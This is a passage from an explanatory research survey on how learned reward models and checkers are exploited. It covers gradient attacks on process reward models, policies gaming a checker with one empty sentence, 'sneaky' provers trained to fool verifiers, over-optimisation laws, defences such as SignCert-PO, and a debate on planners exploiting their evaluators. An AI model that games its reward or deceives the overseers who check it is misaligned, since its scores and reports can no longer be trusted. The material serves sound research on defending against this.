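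The optimiser behind the theorem is still useful. With $z$ for the weights of both networks and $F$ for the direction of the ordinary update, it computes

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

which corrects each step by how much the direction has changed since the last one. In the simple game with loss $xy$, where ordinary updates spiral outwards, 100 of these "optimistic" updates with $\eta=0.1$ spiral in to about 0.6 times the starting distance. In the experiments, switching back to ordinary updates lowered one solver's accuracy from 85.2% to 79.2%.

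### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar problems

To test the checker, Juneja and colleagues let it guide four solvers, which could try each step up to five times. The table compares the average results with those of ReST-MCTS, which trains a process reward model on data from a tree search. MATH500 resembles the training problems more closely than the other four benchmarks do.

| Benchmark | Solver accuracy with ReST-MCTS | Solver accuracy with adversarially trained checker |
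|---|---:|---:|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Adversarial training brought no gain on familiar problems and a modest gain on unfamiliar ones. This fits the purpose of adversarial training, since fixed training data should already cover the common errors in familiar problems. The average gain is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 reported in the paper's abstract. The paper also reports a 5.3-point gain on JEEBench, but that figure matches the gain on OlympiadBench.

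On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the adversarially trained checker beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest solver, however, a prompting method with no trained checker beat both, scoring 47.6% against 43.2% for the adversarially trained checker.

The advantage was larger when the checker's scores were used as a training reward, alongside a reward for the correct final answer. Gemma-3-12B, one of the solvers, then scored 58.6% on JEEBench, compared with 48.2% when it trained on final answers alone and 51.6% with ReST-MCTS. The reward was the sum of all the step scores, so each extra step the checker accepted increased it, which could encourage padding.

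Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM, the method based on disagreement between two reward models, to single steps. It did worse than ReST-MCTS, scoring 62.4% against 69.1% on JEEBench with the largest solver. Enlarging the generator improved the results more than enlarging the checker did, perhaps because a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. These gains show that the finished checker is more useful for solving problems, but its resistance to new attacks is unknown because no fresh generator was trained against it.

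### Two open checkers under attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested trained process reward models from two families. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the solution gets the lowest score of any step.

They began by changing existing solutions or questions in controlled ways, without any search. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

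| Change | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| New wording or order, same meaning | −0.02 to −0.04 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Different numbers in the question only | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Both checkers are rightly insensitive to changes of style. Tiwari and colleagues conclude from all their tests that such models detect fluent text rather than correct reasoning. This fits Skywork, whose score changed little in response to a false assumption, but the Qwen model's score fell steeply for two of the four harmful changes. The results for swapped questions are unclear because Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork in the main text as more sensitive, with many scores falling by about 0.8, but the averages show Qwen as more sensitive.

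Next they used the checker's gradient to search for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They searched using eight solutions to problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American math competition, then tested the string on eight solutions from the 2025 edition. Against the smallest Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a 100-token string raised the average score on the 2025 solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, a string of the same length raised it only from 0.32 to 0.38.

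The search failed against Qwen. Qwen's score for a solution is its lowest step score, which text added after the solution can't raise, so Tiwari and colleagues put the tokens between the question and the solution. Even on the solutions used for the search, the best score with 100 tokens was 0.44, compared with 0.66 without any. Because the search ended with a lower score than it started with, its failure is weak evidence that Qwen is robust.

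Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model on AIME24 problems, with a checker's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the checker, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while true accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen checker, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step, so the lowest step score was perfect.

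To find out what Skywork had rewarded, they had the trained model answer AIME25 problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that depended on style is therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=43\%$$

The other 57% survived rewording, but it need not reflect better reasoning, since the solutions were still almost all wrong.

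The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had little chance of getting a high score by solving them. A stronger model might exploit the checker less. A reward for a correct final answer would also have removed the incentive to write the empty sentence. Juneja and colleagues included such a reward in their training, so the two results don't contradict each other.

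### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a checker, the verifier, against deliberately false solutions to make a language model's reasoning easier for people to follow. They used school maths problems with known answers. One language model, the prover, played two roles. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, a much smaller model, while the "sneaky" prover had to write convincing solutions with a wrong answer.

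In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from all earlier provers. The prover then trained against it. Both restarted from their original weights each round, so only the growing collection of solutions carried over.

The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

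$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a sneaky solution with $V'=0.5$ that accidentally reaches the right answer gets −0.5, which is better than the −1 for an unconvincing one, so the rule puts being convincing first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting the prover's assigned role first, and training went worse. They suspect that the two provers then quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell which prover wrote a solution without checking the mathematics. With the rule above, a very small network could tell the provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

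When the verifier chose the best solution from an equal mixture of right and wrong ones, its choice was correct more often in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers against each round's verifier, using three different rewards. These provers needed more training steps to fool the verifiers from later rounds. Two of the three attacks worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. After the initial round, none worked within 8,000 training steps against a verifier ten times larger. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

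The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for right answers had made its solutions harder to follow, so people judged them less accurately and more slowly. In the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round, until these were as easy to judge as the original model's. This result is based on 15,983 judgements.

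People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence is a pilot study with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, though practice would have reduced it.

The solutions that were easier to check were also less accurate. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for right answers solved about 80%. To avoid this loss, they divide the work between two models. A solver trains only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. A sneaky version of the translator learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and receives the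 right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%, whereas a prover from the ordinary game reached 22.3%. That prover had no separate space to work out the answer before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain part of the gap. They used small models and two rounds, and did not have people test whether the translations were easier to check.

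### A critic that only names the flaw

In all these methods, the language model's reward comes at least partly from the learned checker's score. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arrangement. The generator is the useful model, which writes a biography or a computer program. A learned critic identifies one likely flaw in the result, such as a false date or an input that the program will mishandle, and an external validator checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

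A text that must meet every criterion $c$ in a set $C$ is only as good as its worst result. With $R(c)=1$ for a criterion that it meets and 0 for one that it fails, its overall score is

$$\min_{c\in C} R(c)$$

Checking every criterion takes a lot of work for a long biography and is impossible for a program with infinitely many inputs. The critic instead guesses which criterion gives the minimum. A false alarm does little harm because the validator rejects it. Missing a flaw is worse because the generator then gets full reward for a faulty text.

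Wu and colleagues compared their method with one that checks every fact against Wikipedia, using both to train Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies. Before training, 65.3% of the model's facts were correct. Training with the critic raised this to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for full checking and 72.3% for an ordinary reward model. The critic method used 77,000 checks, while full checking used 439,000.

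The method's gains were smaller in programming. With the stronger of two starting models, it raised the average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a fixed collection of tests raised it to 55.9. The method used 192,000 test runs, compared with 7.86 million for training on the fixed tests.

The critic has to keep training. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the share of its proposed test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biography task with a smaller generator, freezing the critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5%, against 81.7%), but partly because the generator wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, against 21.6 with a critic that kept training. The validator matters even more, since random verdicts left the generator slightly worse than before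 training.

### Right answers by wrong steps

Juneja and colleagues give an example of an error that checking the final answer can't detect. Asked to evaluate $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$, a solver cancels the factor $x-1$ and gets the expected answer, 5, even though cancelling means dividing by zero at that point. The checker trained with ReST-MCTS accepted this step, but Juneja and colleagues' checker rejected it. A checker can therefore learn from labels that compare steps to detect some errors that don't change the final answer.

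Their checker often failed, though, when a solver used a theorem without verifying its conditions. In one case the task concerned the function $f(x)=x/(1+x^2)$ and three positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to 3. The solver had to decide whether

$$f(a)+f(b)+f(c)\le\tfrac32$$

The proof applied Jensen's inequality, which requires $f$ to be concave, but $f$ is concave only up to $\sqrt3$ and one of the numbers may be larger. The conclusion is still true for the simpler reason that no term can exceed 1/2. A label based on the verdict "true" would therefore count this faulty proof as correct.

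Even experts can mislabel such cases. Another of the missed errors concerns the series

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n}$$

The solver claimed that the series converges because its signs alternate. The paper's comment correctly points out that the signs come in longer and longer runs, but it wrongly adds that the series converges conditionally. Each run adds up to about 2 in size, so the partial sums keep swinging back and forth and the series does not converge.

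Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no known answer to compare with. Kirchner and colleagues say that needing known answers limits their method. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to others, but they trained on a single set of school problems and didn't test this. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing. But no encyclopaedia or test run can confirm a critic's claim that a story's ending is unconvincing, so the validator would have to be a person or another learned judge.

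## When the generator is the system being trained

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the small language model to answer every competition problem with one empty sentence, because that sentence happened to get the highest score from its checker. No one had instructed the model to fool the checker. Any policy trained on a learned score can become an attacker in this way. So can a planner, a program that proposes courses of action, predicts where each one leads and carries out the one with the highest predicted value.

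A deliberate attacker tries to widen the gap between score and true value. A policy earns the score itself, which is the sum of the true value and the error:

$$V(s)=V^*(s)+\big[V(s)-V^*(s)\big]$$

The generator can raise its score equally well by producing better answers or answers that the evaluator overrates more, and training moves it towards whichever are easier to find.

Not every error makes the answers worse. Suppose the score is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. An answer that scores $v$ then has an average true value of

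$$v\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true value does, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and an answer that scores 6 is worth 3, so the higher-scoring answer is still better on average. For true quality to fall as the score rises, the evaluator's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

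### The over-optimisation laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both effects. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and defined the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

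They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. Its unit is the nat. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model doesn't change at all. It writes $n$ answers, the reward model picks its favourite, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward $R$ relative to the starting policy followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

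$$R_{\text{bon}}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, which are illustrative rather than fitted.

| Answers sampled | KL in nats | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
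| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, or about 147 samples. By 60,000 samples a third of the gain is lost, although the reward model's score has kept rising. At twice the peak distance, which takes 24 million samples, the chosen answers are no better than random ones.

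Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so they had predicted the later part of the curve before measuring it. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and the gold reward peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$, so a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Cutting $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.79 at 20 nats, so the policy can go nearly three times as far before the gold reward declines, and the peak reward is about a third higher.

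The size of the policy mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes.

In these experiments, the KL penalty, which is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, acted like stopping training early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same change in reward. They doubt that their models could manipulate a reward model on purpose, so the laws may fail for models that can.

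The decline doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true quality, as measured by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about equally well, so these data don't show that the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is right. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

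### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a dataset has $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

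$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among ordinary answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. A policy that moves $K$ nats can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, carry no information about the rest, so they can't be used to pick anything better than the best suitable answer among those $2M$. Moving the policy much further than $\log(pM)$ nats therefore gains nothing.

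Collecting more data raises this ceiling slowly. If we ignore $p$ and the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 41%, and doubling it from its level at a thousand takes a trillion comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the highest gold reward from best-of-$n$ sampling closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$). Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), and the test could not distinguish the two, but $\sqrt M$ fitted poorly (0.803). For the reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted best.

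They trained no policies, and optimised only by choosing among, or reweighting, 8,192 answers per prompt that a fixed language model had already written. Their theory also explains why true reward stops rising better than it explains why true reward then falls. The evaluator that nearly reaches the bound in their proof outputs the exact average true reward given the data. It therefore never overrates answers on average, and optimising it too hard is wasteful but harmless. A neural network isn't guaranteed to avoid overrating answers that are unlike its training data.

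### Sign-certified policy optimisation

If only some of the reward model's scores are unreliable, training could rely less on those and keep the rest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called sign-certified policy optimisation, or SignCert-PO. As in the gibberish attack on reward models, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those with a positive advantage more probable. The advantage $A_j$ of answer $j$ is its score minus the group's average. An error in the size of the advantage changes only the size of the update, but an error in its sign makes a bad answer more probable.

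Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip. For a reward model with the score $w\cdot h$, the product of its last-layer weights and activations, the smallest change to $w$ that flips the sign has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average activation. The method then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Take two answers with an advantage of 0.5, and let $\epsilon=0.1$. If the first lies a distance of 2 from the group's average, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the answer keeps 60% of its advantage. If the second lies at a distance of 10, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training now makes that answer *less* probable. The method is thus suspicious of answers that look very unusual to the reward model but score only a little above the rest.

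The table shows how often a gold model rated the policy's answer above one written by a person. Ordinary training is the same scheme without the reweighting. The other defences include an ensemble of reward models, as well as methods that need the reward model's training data.

| Task and language model | Before training | Ordinary training | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
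| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

In the two instruction-following tests, ordinary training made the language model worse. SignCert-PO avoided this and gave the best result in five of the six tests, though some margins were small and several competing results came from a single run. It adds almost no computing time. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons, and shrank with more data.

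With Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, or chance, as ordinary training continued. With SignCert-PO it stayed at around 60%. Even at its best point, near 100 nats, the ordinary run had a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO reached at the end. This is a better result than Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty, which only set the stopping point on the same curve. But SignCert-PO still needs that penalty. When Ono and colleagues made it very small, the gold reward collapsed with either method.

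They also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method. That makes the comparison fair, but a developer has no gold model and might choose worse settings. $\Delta_j$ measures how fragile a verdict is, not how wrong it is. Answers with a larger $\Delta_j$ agreed with the gold model more often, but a reward model that robustly overrates flattery would still pass this test.

### Must an agent's value function withstand attack?

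These results concern language models trained on a score. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a more capable agent that plans its own actions would exploit its evaluator in the same way.

One side holds that planning is itself an attack on the evaluator. Suppose developers want an agent to make diamonds, but its value network can't tell diamonds from imitations. The agent can make many more imitations than diamonds with the same resources, so the plans with the highest predicted value are plans to make imitations, and a good planner finds one. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive its developers, because its own value network rates the plan highly. Labels may correct the errors that appear in training, but a new environment makes new materials and plans available, and the value network will overrate some of those plans too.

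The number of plans makes this worse. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. If only one in $10^{15}$ is badly overrated, there are 100,000 badly overrated plans, and a perfect search for the highest score would pick one of them.

Proponents of a related argument compare the agent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator has stopped learning. While both networks train, the discriminator corrects its mistakes as the generator finds them. If the discriminator is frozen, the generator only has to raise a fixed score and no longer has to match the real images. Proponents predicted that its images would then drift towards ones that look strange to people, but had not tested this. Many agents have two corresponding parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their value and trains the actor. When human labels stop, the critic stops improving,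 and an actor that keeps training can learn to choose any actions the critic overrates.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent that wants diamonds uses its planning ability to get diamonds, not to find the plan that its own value network rates highest. In his view, a sensible agent has no reason to search for that plan. If it understands that its judgement is fallible, it will avoid the search, much as a careful buyer wouldn't ask a salesman for the most persuasive pitch possible. People consider perhaps three plans for a trip to the shops, and those come from habit and experience, not from a search through everything they could do.

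Turner and others who share this view also point out that the critic's score reinforces only what the actor has done. If the actor never made an imitation during training, no update has strengthened a tendency to make one, however highly the critic would have rated it. The critic shapes the actor's habits, but after training the actor need not use the critic to choose its actions or aim for a high score.

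Critics of this view reply that a capable agent generalises, so one that can work out how to earn money by opening a print shop can also think of printing banknotes, whether or not it did so in training. They also argue that giving the agent values of its own only moves the problem into those values. If a trainer mistakes a picture of a diamond for a diamond and rewards the agent, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Turner answers that a slightly wrong value does limited damage when it is one influence among many, whereas a single overrated plan is enough to make a maximiser go badly wrong. His critics doubt that the difference is so large, and want to see how an agent would acquire values close enough to the intended ones.

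### Bits of selection

Suppose a generator is trained only to produce realistic pictures of faces, and a separate classifier scores how face-like each picture is. An attacker who could alter every pixel could easily find a high-scoring picture that shows nothing recognizable. But if we draw 10,000 samples from the generator and keep the five with the highest scores, those five will probably still be faces. A participant on Turner's side of this dispute bet that they would be.

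Picking the best of 10,000 applies $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13$ bits of selection, because each bit halves the set of candidates. If one picture in $2^b$ from this generator is adversarial, and would outscore every real face, the chance of picking one is roughly

$$10{,}000\times 2^{-b}$$

as long as the result is small. For $b=20$ it is about 1%, and for $b=30$ about one in 100,000. When $b$ is around 13, the chance is 63%. So the procedure is safe only if adversarial pictures are several bits rarer than the selection can reach, and nobody knows $b$ in advance for a real generator. Repetition also uses up the margin. A plan with ten steps, each the best of 10,000 proposals, has up to 133 bits of selection behind it.

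If the generator trains on the classifier's score instead, this protection disappears. Each update makes high-scoring adversarial pictures more common, and the next round samples from the updated generator. A policy that has diverged from its starting point by 100 nats, the peak in Ono and colleagues' ordinary run, could have undergone as much as 144 bits of selection. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about $10^{44}$ samples to diverge as far. The actual amount of selection is probably much smaller, since some of the divergence comes from changes that don't affect the score.

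The two sides agree about one design. If an agent chooses among possible futures with probabilities proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is the evaluator's score and $T$ a small constant, then $U$ has to withstand adversarial inputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at something similar. Aouad and colleagues give its ideal solution, which with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty is

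$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

The difference is the factor $\pi_0(y)$, the answer's probability under the starting policy. It makes strange answers less likely, but a higher score can offset it, and $\lambda$ sets how much higher the score must be. An answer that is $e^{100}$ times rarer than another under that policy needs a score only $100\lambda$ points higher to become equally likely. That is 1 point when $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.1 points when $\lambda=0.001$, the setting at which both of Ono and colleagues' methods collapsed.

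### What the measurements say about the dispute

The measurements support the first side for systems trained directly on a score. Gao and colleagues' policies had no planner and nothing that would lead them to examine their reward model, yet their gold reward fell. Turner is right that training reinforces only what the policy has done, but a policy that writes millions of answers will produce some that the reward model overrates, and training makes each of those more likely.

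The gibberish attack on a top-ranked reward model comes closest to testing the frozen discriminator. Random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, but a generator trained on the frozen model's score produced gibberish that outscored them every time. This confirms that training on the score finds errors that sampling misses. It also supports the claim, which the second side relies on, that such errors are rare where nobody is searching.

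But a generator that never trains on the score isn't safe either. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model had learned only to imitate good answers, yet the gold reward could still fall within 60,000 samples, which is less than 16 bits of selection. The selected answers gradually got somewhat worse without turning into nonsense, so there may be no sharp threshold below which selection is harmless.

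Go programs are an awkward case for both sides. KataGo is a planner that searches for moves its value network rates highly. The network makes serious errors, yet KataGo plays ordinary games far better than any person. This may be partly because an overrated position helps the planner only if the opponent allows it to arise and then fails to punish it, so search often exposes the error. A planner that acts alone has no opponent to help expose such errors.

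None of these experiments tests Turner's central claim, which is about agents that understand their own fallibility and choose how to plan. In all of them, the training algorithm or the selection rule maximised the score without the model choosing to. His argument may hold for an agent that already has roughly the right values, but it gives little reassurance while a learned score is still shaping those values.

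Both sides can agree on one remedy, which is not to freeze the evaluator. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting new human labels and training a new reward model $k$ times during a run. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2.72$, the formula predicts that using four reward models instead of one would add 1.9 to a reward of 1.36. The paper does not test this, and the formula must fail when the number of reward models, $k$, is large, because the gain it predicts grows without limit.

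### Which training schemes are exposed

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several proposals for training safe AI by how likely the main system is to exploit its "helper", the learned evaluator or overseer that trains or checks it. The ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements from March 2023.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
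|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge | Medium | High | High |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Most of these ratings depend on the main system's incentive to fool the helper. In the two high-risk schemes, the helper's verdict is the training signal, so the main system learns, in part, to exploit it. New human feedback can correct this, but the main system may find the helper's errors faster than people can label them, or learn to fool the people as well. Scalable oversight is meant to keep people from being fooled, but it does not protect against an output that deceives both the person and the helper.

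Imitation training gives the model no score to inflate. The closest equivalent to exploiting the helper is memorising the examples, which does little harm. However, the method stops at about human ability. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed this limit by letting an imitation-trained model send questions to copies of itself, then training a new model on the results. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. Its knowledge also allows it to find such questions, and one bad answer could spread to every answer that depends on it.

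An auditing tool supplies no training signal, so training does not directly reward the main system for fooling it. Some selection pressure returns as soon as developers act on the results. If they abandon runs that fail the audit, or change the settings until one passes, they are selecting for systems that pass, and some of those will pass because the tool is wrong. Choosing among twenty attempts applies only about 4 bits of selection, far less than a training run does, but the total grows with each audit that leads to another attempt.

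## Why an attacker with more compute can keep finding weaknesses

A newly trained attacker beat every defended Go program that Tom Tseng and colleagues tested, and Redwood Research's contractors still found failures in its injury classifier after adversarial training. The claim that attackers can keep finding weaknesses rests on experiments like these, each with a limited budget and a particular defence, rather than on a theorem. Some new attacks failed, such as those on Bukharin and colleagues' reward models after two rounds of retraining. A failed attack doesn't prove that an evaluator is safe, because a larger budget or a different search might have succeeded.

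The pattern has three common explanations: the attacker needs only one error, the attacker moves last, and retraining fixes little beyond the errors it uses as examples. Each can be true without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

### One error against all of them

An attacker needs to find only one error to fool an evaluator once, so the defender has to remove every error the attacker could reach or make the remaining ones take too much compute to find. How hard this is depends on how many small flaws the evaluator has, as a toy model with invented numbers illustrates.

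Suppose an evaluator has many separate flaws, and each trial of an attack hits flaw $i$ with probability $p_i$ and never hits two at once. The expected number of trials until the first success is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i\ \text{remaining}} p_i}$$

The defender repairs the largest flaws first, completely and without creating new ones. In one version, $p_i=0.01\times 2^{-(i-1)}$, so each flaw is half as likely to be hit as the one before. The other version has 1,000 flaws with $p_i=0.01/i$, so the probabilities fall much more slowly.

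| Largest flaws repaired | Expected trials if each flaw is half as likely as the last | Expected trials with 1,000 flaws and $p_i=0.01/i$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 13 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 19 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 22 |
| 20 | 52 million | 26 |

With the slowly falling probabilities, an attacker needs only 144 trials even after 500 repairs, and it takes about 905 repairs to raise that number to 1,000. The easiest flaw has a probability of 1% in both versions, so a developer can learn almost nothing from the first successful attack about which version is closer to the truth. The increase in trials needed after several repairs is more informative. For Redwood's classifier, adversarial training only doubled the time that contractors needed per failure, which looks more like the version with many small flaws.

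The defender also has to find the flaws before repairing them. Suppose it uses the same random trials as the attacker and repairs whatever it hits. After $T$ trials, flaw $i$ remains with probability $(1-p_i)^T$. If the defender runs 100,000 trials, a new trial succeeds about once in 69,000 in the first version. In the second, about 149 flaws remain and a new trial succeeds about once in 455, so the attacker needs less than a two-hundredth of the defender's effort. The attacker's advantage in this model is large over a wide range of budgets, but it ends once the defender has found every flaw, and a million trials will almost certainly find all 1,000.

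Real flaws are related and real repairs are imperfect, so retraining on one flaw may fix similar ones, which helps the defender, or create new ones. Training a generator is also a better way to search for flaws than random trials.

An attacker who wants to get one piece of bad content past a filter needs only one error. But when a language model trains on a reward model's scores, an error that affects one answer to one prompt does little harm. The dangerous errors are those that work across many prompts and that the language model can reach from its usual way of writing, so the defender has fewer errors to remove.

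### The advantage of moving last

An attacker can keep studying a frozen evaluator until its compute budget runs out. For example, an adversary trained against earlier networks of the Go program KataGo won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network, while one retrained against that network won 75%.

Moving last only lets the attacker choose the best attack available, and no attack will work well if the evaluator has no serious weakness. In the example of padding, flattery and jargon, moving last guaranteed success against the small network with one defence, but not against the larger network that resisted all three tricks. Moving last can therefore explain the attackers' success only if evaluators without serious weaknesses are unavailable, and there are several reasons why they may be.

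### Whether a robust evaluator can be learned

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable to small changes in their input:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but the computation is infeasible.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

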